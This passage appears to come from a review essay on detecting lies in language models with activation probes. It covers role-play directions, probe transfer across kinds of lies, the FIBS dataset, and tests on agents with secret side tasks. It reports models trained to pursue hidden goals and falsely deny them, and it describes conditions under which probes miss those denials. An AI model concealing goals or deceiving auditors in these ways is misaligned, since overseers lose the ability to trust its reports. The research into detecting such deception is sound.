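Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested directions made from role-play on these replies. Their method, which is related to persona vectors, has the model play deceptive and honest characters. They added characters who know something and deny it, along with honest counterparts. On Llama 3.3 70B, a detector made from these added characters flagged 88% of the lies, most of which were false denials. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed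 knowledge, because it was detecting the words "I do not know".

The three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 at separating lies from honest replies when every reply was exactly "I do not know the answer" (78 lies and 112 honest replies). Random directions reached 0.733, which is possible because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and the model's states reflect the questions. The role-play directions' scores are therefore no evidence that they detect lying in these replies.

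The researchers then returned to the definition of a false denial, which is a denial by a model that knows the answer. They could look for that knowledge without any examples of lying. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, all written by the AI model Claude Opus. They forced the same denial after each question and took the difference between the average states for the two sets. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, where random directions reached 0.755. It narrowly beat random directions in Qwen but failed to beat them in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test on.

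This is as close as the research on lying comes to using a definition, though the researchers applied the definition themselves and never gave it to the model. The resulting direction is narrow, since most lies aren't denials of knowledge. It was weaker than the role-play directions on the other lies in the benchmark, and it failed on a Mistral model trained to conceal the user's gender.

### Several concepts, or one concept mixed with form

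Natarajan and colleagues interpret a model as representing several things that people group together as deception. Alternatively, the model may have one representation of saying something it takes to be false, which the probes' training sets keep mixing with instructions, templates, roles and obedience. On either view, probes should transfer badly. Once the confounds are removed, though, probes should transfer to new kinds of lies if the model has a single concept, but not if it has several.

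Poor transfer alone isn't enough to decide between them, even when the information is clearly present. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested logistic probes two-thirds of the way through a Mistral model. The probes scored 0.84 on lies in a persuasion game, 0.56 on denials of a user's gender, 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, and 0.13 on false denials of knowledge. New probes, trained separately on each dataset using the model's states at a follow-up question, scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

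Better evidence comes from probes trained on several kinds of lie and tested on another. Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.732 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. When trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, they averaged 0.850, or 0.915 excluding the false denials of knowledge. Training on more varied lies therefore helped the probes detect lies outside the training set, as we would expect if the kinds have something in common that a single dataset obscures. Von Klinski and colleagues' added examples and the overlap between instructed and spontaneous lies also support this.

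I think the mixing accounts for most of the published failures, because so many of the training sets contain an obvious confound, but it probably doesn't account for all of them. Ying and colleagues compared sycophantic lies with honest answers to the same question under the same biography, which leaves little room for a template to interfere, and probes for plain truth still failed on them. The gap also widened between the base and chat models, which suggests a difference in the model and not just in the data. Their erasure experiment is weaker evidence for separate concepts, since a direction that works on only one dataset may reflect how that dataset's statements were written.

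### Training on many forms

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the most varied training data of these studies. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie, role-play and misreported results from software tools. In most of the transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or false, and all four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "yes" is a lie. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the text or common knowledge is always enough to tell which ones do.

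The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents with a secret side task. On one set of these tasks, the best probe for their largest Qwen model had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. Scores kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to the full dataset. Each smaller sample drew equally on all 28 sources, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of examples.

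The more important tests used lies that no reader could detect from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight models that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied both the goal it had and goals it didn't have. The probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC above 90% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. The probes had been trained almost entirely on lies that the text itself exposes, so these results show generalization from one form of lying to another.

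The probe may not have been necessary. The researchers also compared how likely each model was to admit or deny having lied when asked, and this simple measure had a median of 91.3% over the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The result also doesn't show that lying has a single direction, because the probe was a small network that combines many tokens and layers and could have learned several. On most of the larger agents, however, averages of simple probes scored within five points of it, so the data seem to matter more than the probe's design.

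More variety does not always help. Al Zami and colleagues raised the number of questions their role-playing characters answered from 30 to 150, varying the topics, formats and types of manipulation. The average score on Liars' Bench fell slightly, to 0.881, while the best single group of questions gave 0.911. Because the characters stayed the same, the new questions varied the subject and setting more than the ways of lying.

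The probe also misses some lies. One of the hidden-goal models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of these denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt said that the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally but still denied the goal, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model doesn't, in a sense, believe that it has the goal. An auditor who questions a model in the wrong role could therefore get a false answer that the probe doesn't flag.

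FIBS also covers only statements that the model takes to be false. A salesman who mentions a car's new tyres but not its accident has said nothing untrue, so there is little reason to expect a probe trained on falsehoods to detect the deception.
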